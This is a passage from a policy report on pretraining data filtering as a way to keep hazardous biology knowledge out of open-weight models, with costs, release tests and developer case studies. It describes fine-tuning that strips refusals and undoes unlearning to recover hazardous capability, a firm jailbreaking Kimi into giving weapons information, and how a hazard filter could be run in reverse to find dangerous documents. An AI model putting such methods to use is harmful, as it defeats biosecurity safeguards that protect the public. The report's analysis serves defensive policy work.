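Testing only the released version of a model can miss knowledge hidden by its refusals. On a set of written questions about planning and carrying out biological attacks, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts, though it still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored three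 to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already available, and this contributed to its decision to publish. A small developer could make a similar argument cheaply by showing that its model is weaker than others already in circulation. Meta did roughly this in its report, which found its coding model at or below the level of comparable open models. But a removal requirement concerns whether the knowledge is absent, and a model can contain plenty of hazardous knowledge without adding to the risk from models already available.

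Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so their comparison understated what those models could do in the worst case. Two of the rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for the SecureBio tests. This timing problem would be worse for a small team that needs months to test, because each new release changes the comparison.

The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues had expected gpt-oss to do worse, because o4-mini had not had this reduction. Casper and colleagues contrast the result with more successful filtering experiments and suggest that the outcome may depend on implementation details. Model reports often omit those details, which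 makes it hard to know what went wrong. OpenAI noticed the problem only because it had another model to compare with, which a small developer often lacks.

### Tests with people

Question sets measure a model's answers, but a regulator cares about what a person could do with them. RAND (2024) tested this by having twelve teams of three plan fictional biological attacks. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

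That design needs up to 2,880 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost up to $288,000 before paying the judges, more than four times the $62,500 of GPU time for one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. It is also not very sensitive. RAND's researchers wanted to make later tests more sensitive by including more models and more people, which would raise the cost.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. The group with language models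 did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

If each participant worked 40 hours at $25 an hour, pay alone would come to $153,000. Laboratory space, materials and supervision would probably cost more than that. When so few people succeed, a trial of this size can miss a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many participants as this one.

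Laboratory trials are a poor way to verify removal. A tester would have to show that novices do worse with the filtered model than with an unfiltered one. If strong commercial models barely change how often novices complete the tasks, the difference between two 7-billion-parameter models would almost certainly be too small to see. A small developer could spend several times its training budget and learn nothing about its filter. Trials are more useful for deciding which kinds of model need a removal requirement, and governments or foundations can pay for that once.

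Guerra also argues that all such tests are limited, because getting information from a model is only one small step in an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers test only parts of it.

### Costs that do not shrink with the model

Most of the computing costs fall as models get smaller, but developers still need trusted experts to choose questions close enough to real hazards to be informative, and to judge answers that cannot safely go to an ordinary contractor. Two biosecurity specialists working on this full-time for two weeks at $100 an hour each would cost $16,000. That is about a quarter of the GPU cost of pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 32 times the cost of a project that spent $500 fine-tuning a downloaded model.

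Access to test material is another fixed cost. Even the WMDP papers on proxy knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues used for their fine-tuning tests, are available only to researchers who register and apply. More sensitive tests need stricter agreements and secure storage. Testing can also produce a model that needs guarding. Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their fine-tuned models private and described their procedure only in general terms. A university group that normally works in shared folders and public code repositories would have to set up something more secure and make sure nobody leaks or keeps the modified model.

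Legal costs are harder to estimate. Export-control rules were a concern even for the harmless WMDP questions, and a developer that writes more realistic ones would need legal advice before sharing them with foreign colleagues or an outside laboratory. Test records may also create legal risk. If a developer finds a warning sign and releases the model anyway, an injured party could later cite the test report as evidence, whereas a competitor that never tested would have no report to hand over. Unless a removal requirement protects good-faith testing, some developers may prefer to test less.

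Failing to draw out a capability doesn't show that it is absent, however much a developer spends on testing. If a tester gets a model to answer 40% of the questions, its best possible score is at least 40%. Someone with better data or more patience might get 60%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* discusses a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove, without revealing the model, that it ran a particular test and got a particular result. This would deter false reporting, but according to the review, it cannot prove that a model entirely lacks hazardous capabilities.

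This limit favours weak testers. OpenAI used its best training methods and a team that knows the model thoroughly. A three-person start-up would probably extract less from the same model and report a lower figure, which would look like better evidence of removal. A fair rule would have to specify the method and effort as well as the score. Making those requirements stricter would raise costs for the developers with the least money.

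### Whether small developers can get help

Software is the easiest part of release testing to share. Reflection AI ran its biology tests in Inspect AI, a free evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute, and O'Brien and colleagues released their evaluation code. Language models can also do some of the grading, which saves expert hours, though it is not yet clear how many. Reflection AI used a jury of three open-weight models to grade written answers. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, say their automatic grader needs more rigorous study before anyone can draw firm conclusions about its effectiveness.

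Some companies can get help from outside specialists. SecureBio worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss. Reflection AI lists tests by the security companies Gray Swan, which examined its model's resistance to hostile prompts, and Irregular, which examined the model's capacity for cyberattacks. Neither company is a useful guide to what a small developer could obtain. Reflection AI, for example, trained its model on more than 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs. The specialists do not appear to publish prices. *BioTIER* (2026) observes that most frontier firms now run proprietary biosecurity tests, which a small developer can't use.

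Public institutes test some open-weight models, but they seem to choose the ones that matter most to governments. The UK institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers cyberattacks but not biology. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 (CNAS, 2026). At that rate, CAISI could not test every small developer's release. Neither institute appears to run a testing service that any developer can book.

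In one encouraging exception, researchers from the UK institute helped EleutherAI design and run the tests in *Deep Ignorance*. A small developer can therefore get this kind of help as a research partner if its project interests the institute, but it has no right to a test before each release.

A donor-funded project may eventually fill part of the gap. RAND's *Canary* is a joint project with the AI evaluation non-profit METR to test frontier models before release and share the results. One of its stated aims is to lower barriers for responsible research. Because it focuses on frontier systems, it is more likely to help small developers by publishing methods than by testing their models.

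Reusing other people's test results is harder than it should be. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that biological evaluations are difficult to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A small developer can't easily show that its model resembles one that has already passed if the earlier report doesn't explain how the testers reached their result.

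Requiring tests for fewer models would save more than subsidising the tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies only to open models near the frontier in areas relevant to risk, partly to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem. For these models, it recommends a larger safety margin than for closed models, because developers cannot add controls after release. A low-cost screening test could identify most models outside this group, although a specialist biological model might need closer attention than its general ability suggests.

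The cheapest arrangement for developers who adapt existing models would be to test the base model thoroughly once and let them all rely on the result. If 100 developers shared a $288,000 red-team exercise, each would pay $2,880. Each could then repeat the $170 fine-tuning test on its own version to check that the result still held. This would work for filtered base models but not for models that rely on unlearning, which ordinary fine-tuning can undo.

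## Observed practice: which developers filter, and with what resources

No general rule has yet required open-weight developers to filter, so their documents show what they do voluntarily. Few of them distinguish removing hazardous knowledge from removing abuse or badly written text. OpenAI and EleutherAI give the clearest statements, and their resources were very different.

### OpenAI's reused filter

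OpenAI filtered the training text for its gpt-oss models for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, reusing filters from GPT-4o, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes those filters as OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that checks text for harmful content, and other safety classifiers. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, child abuse imagery, hate and violence. The gpt-oss card covers the filtering in one sentence, and its passage on training data doesn't give thresholds, error rates or the amount of text removed.

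Filtering was probably a small expense for OpenAI. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or $8.4 million at $4 an hour. OpenAI says only that the corpus contained "trillions of tokens". *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports using 15.5 trillion tokens to train another large open-weight model. If OpenAI's corpus was the same size, filtering it at EleutherAI's slow rate would take about 81,000 GPU-hours, or 4% of the training time. At the rate of the FineWeb-Edu quality filter, it would take 6,200 hours, or 0.3%. For EleutherAI's own model, filtering took the equivalent of 18% of the training time.

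OpenAI played down filtering in the earlier GPT-4o card, writing that most effective safety work comes after pretraining because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. That view is reasonable for a closed model, whose owner can keep adding safeguards. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add safeguards once the weights are public.

The finding that gpt-oss matched o4-mini in biology is weaker evidence against filtering than it may appear. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filters. If it did, the comparison tests only the effect of halving several biology datasets. They also suggest that an attacker might get no quick gain from training gpt-oss on more biology text. That may be true of text similar to what OpenAI kept, but it doesn't follow for the text the filters removed.

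### Meta, Google and the evidence of test scores

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes filtering for dual-use knowledge as "widely used in production models". It cites reports on Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and Dolma, a corpus that the American non-profit Ai2 built for its Olmo models. The claim is hard to assess without knowing what each developer removed, because "filtering" can also mean removing hate speech, personal details or junk.

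Meta has since moved from Llama to a family of models called Muse. It says its protections for the first, Muse Spark, start with "filtering the data the model learns from". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) concludes that the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" level in chemistry and biology before safeguards. The evaluators tested the model after pretraining, so any filtering had left in enough knowledge for that rating. The report's chapter on safeguards for these subjects covers refusals and user monitoring, though Meta adds that it hasn't listed every measure.

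In October 2026 Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. It can't monitor people who run the model on their own machines. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions additional safety training after pretraining but no data filtering. Fine-tuning has repeatedly undone safety training of this kind in other models.

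Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark, has a fuller list of safety measures. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card hosted by a company that adapts open models, lists three from training: curated examples of safe behaviour, rewards and penalties based on whether the model followed Meta's policies, and synthetic data about privacy. It does not list removing hazardous knowledge. Even if Meta had filtered Glimmer's web text, the model could still have learned some of the removed biology from Muse Spark.

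The card also reports biology scores for Glimmer and three rivals. MBCT is SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The EleutherAI rows come from the release-test results above and show how filtering affected a much weaker model.

| Model | Parameters | WMDP-Bio | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, blocklist filter | 6.9 billion | 39.9% | – |
| EleutherAI, unfiltered | 6.9 billion | 52.8% | – |
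| Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 84.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 31 billion | 85.9% | 50.6% |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 86.5% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 89.1% | 58.9% |

Whatever the four companies removed, their models still have most of the proxy knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures. Some of the models may have been trained on the test's questions, which have been public since March 2024. Glimmer's training data, for instance, run to January 2026. All four models also beat the median expert on MBCT, but prior exposure is a poor explanation for those scores because SecureBio keeps that test private.

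A company whose model scores high on both tests may still have filtered its training data. It could have deleted explicit weapons instructions and kept the virology papers, which would barely lower the scores. Such a filter would leave the model nearly as useful, but it would not satisfy a removal requirement that set a limit on WMDP-Bio scores.

### Moonshot filters for hacking

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published a before-and-after result for a different hazard, cyberattacks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material on the subject from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

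According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found the material in its midtraining text and in its reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Models can therefore pick up a hazardous skill well after pretraining. A developer that filters only its web corpus would miss these practice tasks, and a text search for blocklisted terms would also miss them if the danger lies in the task itself.

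On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar model without these measures. It failed twice as often but still did better than the previous Kimi model. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that advance the frontier of cyberattack capability, a much looser standard than removing the capability.

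Moonshot could also afford a comparison model. If it filtered data only in the later training stages, the two versions could have shared one pretraining run, which would have kept the extra cost down.

A legal motive is possible but doubtful. The Indian Express reports that China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, but Moonshot must have prepared its training data earlier than that, although it may have expected such rules.

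Neither newspaper mentions biology, but other evidence suggests that Chinese developers have done little to prevent biological misuse. When Meta put harmful biology requests from the BioTIER test to several models, Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2%, DeepSeek-R1 13.3%, and Meta's own assistant 98.0%. On two sets of virology and pathogen questions that specialists had marked for refusal, neither Chinese model refused any. Refusals are the cheapest safeguard, so these companies either saw little danger or had little interest in preventing it.

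A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model has hazardous knowledge, because a developer that had filtered its data thoroughly might see no point in training refusals as well. Kimi K3's test scores make it unlikely that Moonshot filtered this thoroughly. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security firm Mindgard says it got Kimi 2.6 to produce information about chemical and biological weapons after a week's work. The article doesn't describe anyone checking whether the information was accurate.

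Outsiders can't search the training data to check whether Moonshot or Meta filtered it. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published the weights, the code and its data collection method, but not the datasets. Meta discloses less about Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* lists the model's training data, training methods and parameter count as undisclosed.

### What EleutherAI needed

EleutherAI discloses the most of any developer here. Its model page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* links to the code, the paper and 18 models, most of them with copies saved at intervals during training. The page also names the source of every major part of the training text and gives the share of each specialist collection in the annealing data. Another developer could use this material to check the filter and repeat the work.

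EleutherAI's models would be hard to use in a product. EleutherAI states that they are for research and not for deployment. They work only in English, do not follow instructions and often produce repetitive text. The page for the unfiltered baseline showed 225 downloads in the previous month, compared with more than 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b. EleutherAI has shown that a small organisation can filter a corpus and train on the result, but it has not tried to show that such an organisation can turn a filtered model into something people want to use, which takes further training and money.

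The project used GPUs donated by CoreWeave, its partners' staff, and, for its fine-tuning attacks, the British research supercomputer Isambard. A fellowship paid part of Kyle O'Brien's costs. But pretraining all 18 models took only about 3% of the GPU-hours that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b.

Other developers publish careful descriptions of their data but filter it for different purposes. Ai2 used topic and quality classifiers for Olmo 3, and the model-hosting company Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu with a filter that selects educational text. These filters are not evidence that either developer filters out hazardous knowledge.

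### Biological models can sort by species

Developers of specialised biological models have filtered more consistently. The protein study describes data filtering as the preferred safeguard for such models and gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) from its training data but could keep those that infect bacteria. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Their model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins.

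Developers can filter biological sequences with few resources because biologists have already labelled them. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, and the NCBI Taxonomy, a standard catalogue, places that organism on a family tree. A developer chooses a branch, such as all viruses, and removes every record under it. The developer needs no blocklist, labelled papers, classifier or threshold, and can do the sorting on an ordinary computer.

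The protein researchers used these labels to define six nested groups, from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to influenza A alone. Only the widest group requires the developer to compare sequences as well as read labels, because it includes proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones. Choosing among the narrower groups also takes some expert judgement about which viruses are pathogens of concern.

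Ordinary text has no such catalogue. A page that mentions influenza might be a vaccination notice or a laboratory protocol, and a program has to be trained on examples to tell them apart.

Species labels record where a sequence came from, not what it can do, so using them to filter out viruses leaves bacterial toxins in the data. Such a filter also misses viral sequences with wrong or missing labels.

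It is uncertain whether the exclusion protects Evo 2 against misuse. Other researchers fine-tuned the model on the viral genomes its makers had left out, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how capable the model would have been with those genomes in its training data.

### What small teams say holds them back

Stella Biderman told Goldman that secrecy, as well as expense and slowness, hinders such research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the means, but they keep their pretraining methods private for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright claims. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.

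That secrecy adds to small developers' costs, because they have to find out for themselves which classifier works or which threshold damages a model's knowledge of ordinary biology, even when a company has already learned this. OpenAI's sentence about reusing its filters includes no details that other developers could use.

Biderman was describing the expense of research, not estimating what compliance would cost a developer who adopts a tested filter. EleutherAI's pretraining contract was worth about 41 times the highest cost estimate for its filtering run.

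The research is far from finished. On the model page, EleutherAI hopes for future work on other hazards, better filters and the effect of model size, all of which would require more pretraining. The protein researchers, some of them from a government institute, trained no models at their largest size, 3 billion parameters, with the two narrowest of their four filters, and at that size they checked how fast performance recovered at only four points. They don't say why, but limited compute is a likely reason. Until someone funds such studies, a small developer that filters a larger model or a new subject is partly doing research.

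### Reasons other than money

A developer that doesn't filter may think its model is harmless. Meta gives this reason for publishing Muse Glimmer. In the model card, as copied by Unsloth, Meta reports that Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, which is already public, on every biology test listed, and concludes that the release is unlikely to make new threats possible.

Other developers want their models to know biology, and a company that sells medical competence has a commercial reason to filter lightly, however cheap filtering is. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a focus on science and advertises that the larger model nearly matches o3 in realistic conversations about health. It also suggests that open models could be especially valuable for health care where cost and privacy matter. Meta invested specifically in health for Muse Spark, according to *Life After Llama*.

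Lack of money can't be the main reason the largest firms leave hazardous knowledge in their models. Moonshot could pay to filter for cyberattacks and to train a model for comparison, so it could probably have paid to filter for biology too. Small developers' reasons are harder to determine. A group that has never filtered may lack the money, may have no customer or law requiring it to filter, or may never have considered filtering. Its model card would look the same in each case, and would also look the same if the group had filtered without mentioning it.

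## Shared filters, labels and cleaned datasets: what reuse can save

Large companies keep their filters private, so a small developer can reuse only what other groups have published. For hazardous biology, most of this material comes from two projects, WMDP and *Deep Ignorance*.

### What a developer can download

O'Brien and colleagues have published 18 models on Hugging Face, along with the unfiltered text mixes they used for pretraining and annealing. A developer who downloads both mixes gets all 499 million documents, including the ones the project filtered out. The filtering code is also public, but the collection does not include a cleaned corpus or the trained filter classifier.

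A developer therefore has instructions for making the filter but still has to apply for the WMDP papers, build the blocklist and train the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues also had to make their own blocklist, because the WMDP team did not share the list of keywords it had used to keep biosecurity topics out of its harmless papers.

The models are easier to reuse. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* page lists English as their only language and Apache 2.0 as their licence, which permits commercial use and modification. EleutherAI has also been uploading the original training files that developers need to resume training smoothly.

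A small developer could start from a model already trained on 500 billion filtered tokens and do only the annealing. At the project's speed, annealing on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,420 GPU-hours, or $5,700 at $4 an hour, compared with $62,500 for the full run. However, the developer would inherit a model trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly three pages of English, and many products need to handle much longer documents.

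Other teams have published tools that sort text for different purposes. The labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* include each document's subject, so a developer could use them to find biology pages and run a hazard classifier on those alone. littlelearner-ll's *LittleCurriculum Filter* detects text beyond primary-school level, so it would remove hazardous biology along with nearly everything else an adult would ask about. The download is under 360 megabytes, small enough to share easily, and includes two trained classifiers, word lists and a script that filters a file with one command.

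Filters for abusive text are a poor substitute for filters that target hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Open safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard are limited because they classify a chatbot's requests and answers, whereas a data filter is used to select which documents, such as virology papers, belong in a corpus.

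| Resource | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers | 24,453 papers on proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology | A filter, and open access to the proxy-knowledge papers |
| O'Brien and colleagues, code and text | Filtering code and 499 million unfiltered documents | A trained classifier and a cleaned corpus |
| O'Brien and colleagues, models | 18 English-language models, most of them filtered | Training to follow instructions |
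| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Labels for 23.6 billion documents | A label for hazardous knowledge |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text | A label for hazardous knowledge |
| littlelearner-ll | Trained classifiers, word lists and a script | A version for hazardous subjects |

### The saving

*Deep Ignorance* reports a filtering overhead of 0.83% of training compute, about 70% of which went on making the filter. A developer that received the finished filter would only have to run it, which would cut the overhead to about 0.25%. With a cleaned corpus, the developer would only have to download the files, and the overhead would fall to almost nothing.

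Reuse saves money mostly by reducing labour. Making the filter would take about 92 GPU-hours, or $370, at the speed of the original training run. The real figure is probably higher, because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does, but it is still small compared with the $25,000 that two months of an engineer's time might cost. The table applies the same assumed salary to a developer training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The shorter working times are guesses.

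| What others have shared | Share of training compute | GPU cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled papers and code, as now | 0.83% | $520–$11,900 | Two months, $25,000 |
| A trained filter | 0.25% | $150–$11,500 | One week, $2,900 |
| A cleaned corpus | Almost none | Almost none | One day, $600 |

The costs in all three rows apply only if someone else has already paid for the expert labels. If a hundred developers each spent $25,000 rebuilding the same filter, they would spend $2.5 million on work that one group could do once and publish.

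Reusing a shared filter would save developers of the smallest models the largest share of their compute, because building a filter can take more compute than training such a model.

A trained filter would also help the many developers who adapt existing models and need to check only their own fine-tuning data. For 300 million tokens, the classifier's share of the filtering would take a little over a minute on one H100 at training speed. At the much slower rate of the actual filtering run, it would take about an hour and a half and cost $6. Publishing the trained classifier would help these developers more than publishing a cleaned corpus, because they don't pretrain.

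### Costs that sharing does not remove

A cleaned public corpus doesn't cover a company's private data. A company that trains on laboratory notebooks or patient records has to filter them itself, but it can run a downloaded filter on its own machines without showing the data to anyone.

Specialist text also needs to be filtered separately. Half of the annealing mix in *Deep Ignorance* came from sources other than the web corpus, and academic papers made up 23% of the mix. A developer that adds its own collection of papers to a cleaned web corpus may put back much of what the filter removed.

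Filtering across many languages is harder, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open technical problem. Some of the blocklist's terms, such as names of viruses and cell lines, look the same in many languages, but others, such as "immune complexes", need translating. A simple text search also works badly in languages like Turkish or Finnish, where words take many endings. The classifier would need examples in other languages, because its makers trained it on English. The MoganBERT-TR team had to build its own quality classifier for Turkish, even though such classifiers are common in English.

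A filter built for one hazard may let another through by design. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on WMDP's cybersecurity documents as examples of text to keep, so a developer that also wanted to remove hacking knowledge would have to relabel those documents and retrain the classifier. For radiological and nuclear weapons, someone would first have to collect example documents.

Developers who reuse a filter also still have to test it. A filter that works on one corpus may work badly on another, so shared test results are little guide to how it will perform on a developer's private data. The $170 fine-tuning test from the release-test estimates would still be worth running on each finished model. Someone also has to maintain the filter, since scientists keep publishing and a blocklist made in 2025 won't contain the name of a virus discovered in 2027.

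### What quality filters show about adoption

Developers already share filters when the results improve their models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues took their web text from DCLM, whose makers had filtered it for quality, and used a copy from which the company Zyphra had removed duplicates. Each group skipped work that an earlier group had done. O'Brien and colleagues chose DCLM partly because other teams had trained strong open models on it. Developers reuse FineWeb-Edu in a similar way, and the *LittleLearner* team used it to work out the price of labelling a corpus.

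Developers can attach conditions to a quality classifier they share. Users are asked to give their contact details and accept conditions before downloading *KYS-Modernbert-Quality-Scorer*, which imitates a larger language model's judgements cheaply enough to score 100 million documents. A hazard classifier could be shared in the same way.

Adoption of the filtered models has been modest. On the Hugging Face page for the *Deep Ignorance* collection, the unfiltered pretraining mix had about 2,350 downloads and the annealing mix about 2,100, while the model filtered with the blocklist throughout had 161. Download counts are a rough measure, since one user may download a file many times, but they suggest more demand for the project's ordinary text than for its filtered models. The clearest reuse of a filtered model is in research by Shang and colleagues, who used one as a teacher for Zephyr-7B.

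Unlike a quality filter, which benefits the developer who uses it, a hazard filter mainly protects people who will never use the model, and it may remove some useful biology knowledge. Making the filter free removes the expense but doesn't give developers a reason to use it. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, writes that open-weight developers are "only now barely investing" in filtering, which he calls the simplest approach to the problem.

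The makers of popular corpora could remove hazardous documents before publication. Every developer who downloaded a corpus for its quality would then get a filtered one, even if they had no concern about biological weapons. This would be the cheapest way to reach small developers, but it would also give a few dataset makers a great deal of influence over what open models learn.

### Running the filter in reverse

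Someone who wants to collect hazardous documents can find them with the same filter that developers use to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of collecting suitable text may be the main obstacle to restoring the removed knowledge, so publishing a good filter could make that knowledge easier to restore.

With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. If these documents are of average length for the corpus, a misuser might get roughly 4.7 billion tokens from them, some fifteen times as many as the project used in its longest fine-tuning attacks. Much of that text would be harmless or of little use, but the classifier's scores would help the misuser choose what to read first.

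O'Brien and colleagues write that they avoided releasing "our dataset of filtered pretraining data" out of caution. The phrase could mean the removed documents or the cleaned corpus, and their collection includes neither. Publishing the cleaned corpus would have much the same effect as publishing the removed documents, because the original mix is public and anyone could compare it with the cleaned version to find what was removed.

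However, withholding the documents gives only limited protection. Anyone can download the original mix and the code, and a person who obtained or imitated the labelled papers could rebuild the filter for a few hundred dollars of GPU time plus labour. A search engine can also find the documents, which are public web pages and papers. The WMDP papers, which experts selected, probably suit fine-tuning better than anything the filter would find on the web.

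These replies are fairly convincing for proxy knowledge in biology, because a filter trained on harmless stand-ins finds more of the same. They are much less convincing for a filter trained on real weapons information, which would help someone find the most hazardous material. A more precise filter would discard less of a developer's harmless text, but it would also work better as a search tool.

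A filtered corpus reveals less about which documents are hazardous when the filter is crude. The blocklist alone removes about 34.5 million pretraining documents, and nearly eight in nine of them appear to be harmless, so someone who compared the filtered corpus with the original would still have to sort through them all to find the hazardous ones. Dataset makers could therefore publish corpora filtered with the blocklist and share precise classifiers only with developers they have vetted. However, a small developer without institutional backing might find it harder to pass the vetting than to filter the data.

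### Shared errors

When many developers use one filter, its mistakes affect all their models. If the filter misses a type of document, such as plain-language lectures with few technical terms, every model can learn from those documents. Someone who discovers the gap in one model can look for it in the others.

The *Deep Ignorance* classifier could have such gaps. O'Brien and colleagues supplemented the WMDP papers with rewritten versions and with labelled web pages, but the language models that produced the rewrites and labels may have gaps too.

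A shared filter can also remove harmless text from many models' training data at once. The paper's sample of blocklist terms includes "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small, and "aedes albopictus", the tiger mosquito. Any page containing both terms, such as advice on Zika for pregnant women, would meet the blocklist's two-term threshold. The sample also includes "inactivated vaccine" and elvitegravir, an HIV drug. If developers skipped the classifier to save money, open models in general might contain less knowledge about infectious disease, and users would have few alternatives.

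O'Brien and colleagues conclude in their plain-language account that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. They base this on broad tests of general ability, but a benchmark with few questions about Zika would not detect the loss of pages about it.

Private filters make mistakes too, and outsiders are less likely to find them. With a public filter, a doctor who finds that models can't answer questions about a common drug can report the problem, and one correction can reach every developer who uses the filter, though it won't fix models already trained. Developers could limit shared errors by using several independent filters, but they would save less.

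### Who decides what models may know

Whoever writes a shared filter decides what many models can learn. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for keeping dangerous information out of models work equally well on political or historical facts. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keyword lists based on the government's "core socialist values".

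A government could use the code from *Deep Ignorance* for censorship with few changes. The code takes one set of documents to remove and another to keep, and the first set could be articles about a banned movement instead of papers about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues say their method could apply to other subjects. If they are right that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents, it might also work well for removing knowledge of a little-reported massacre.

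Ball and Hackemann think that only well-resourced organisations can misuse pretraining filters directly, because doing so requires training a large model. They also describe a cheaper, indirect method, which is to filter or manipulate public data and so influence other people's models without the developers knowing. They say this is why Western models have been found to censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese. A widely used cleaned corpus would create the same opportunity in other languages, and small developers, who depend most on public data, would be the least able to check it.

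Ball and Hackemann consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and want it to continue. They recommend competition between different models, better auditing and public education. The equivalent precautions for a shared filter would be to publish its criteria, keep the unfiltered text available and let developers choose among filters from different makers. O'Brien and colleagues have partly done this by releasing the original text and models trained with several strengths of filtering.

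How a team shares its filtering work affects how much choice other developers have. In its filtering experiments, Anthropic adjusted the classifier's threshold to balance safety against usefulness for its own requirements. Someone who downloads a cleaned corpus has to accept the balance its makers chose. If the makers published a hazard score for every document, a gene-therapy company and the maker of a homework tutor could set different thresholds. But a public list of documents ranked by hazard would be more useful to someone planning harm than any other form of sharing.

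The risk of censorship is a good reason to keep hazard filters narrow and open to inspection, but it doesn't mean small developers would be better off without them. Without shared filters, large companies that don't publish their criteria would decide what to filter. Censorship would be a greater danger if a law required every developer to use one official filter, because nobody could avoid its errors by choosing another.

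### Restricting new data at the source

Filtering doesn't stop a user who already has the relevant data, and O'Brien now thinks his own paper made the method look too promising. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that a model adds little for someone who can already find the hazardous text. He had changed his mind by autumn 2026, after seeing how much AI agents sped up his own work even though he already knew how to code. He would like developers to invest in models that can neither learn the hazardous subject nor reason about it when a user supplies the text, but he says the science for this isn't ready.

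Another approach is to restrict access to the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, then set out a proposal and compared it to the rules that protect health records. Newsmax quotes the paper's twelve authors as wanting to limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", while most biological data would stay open.

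*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Data |
|---|---|
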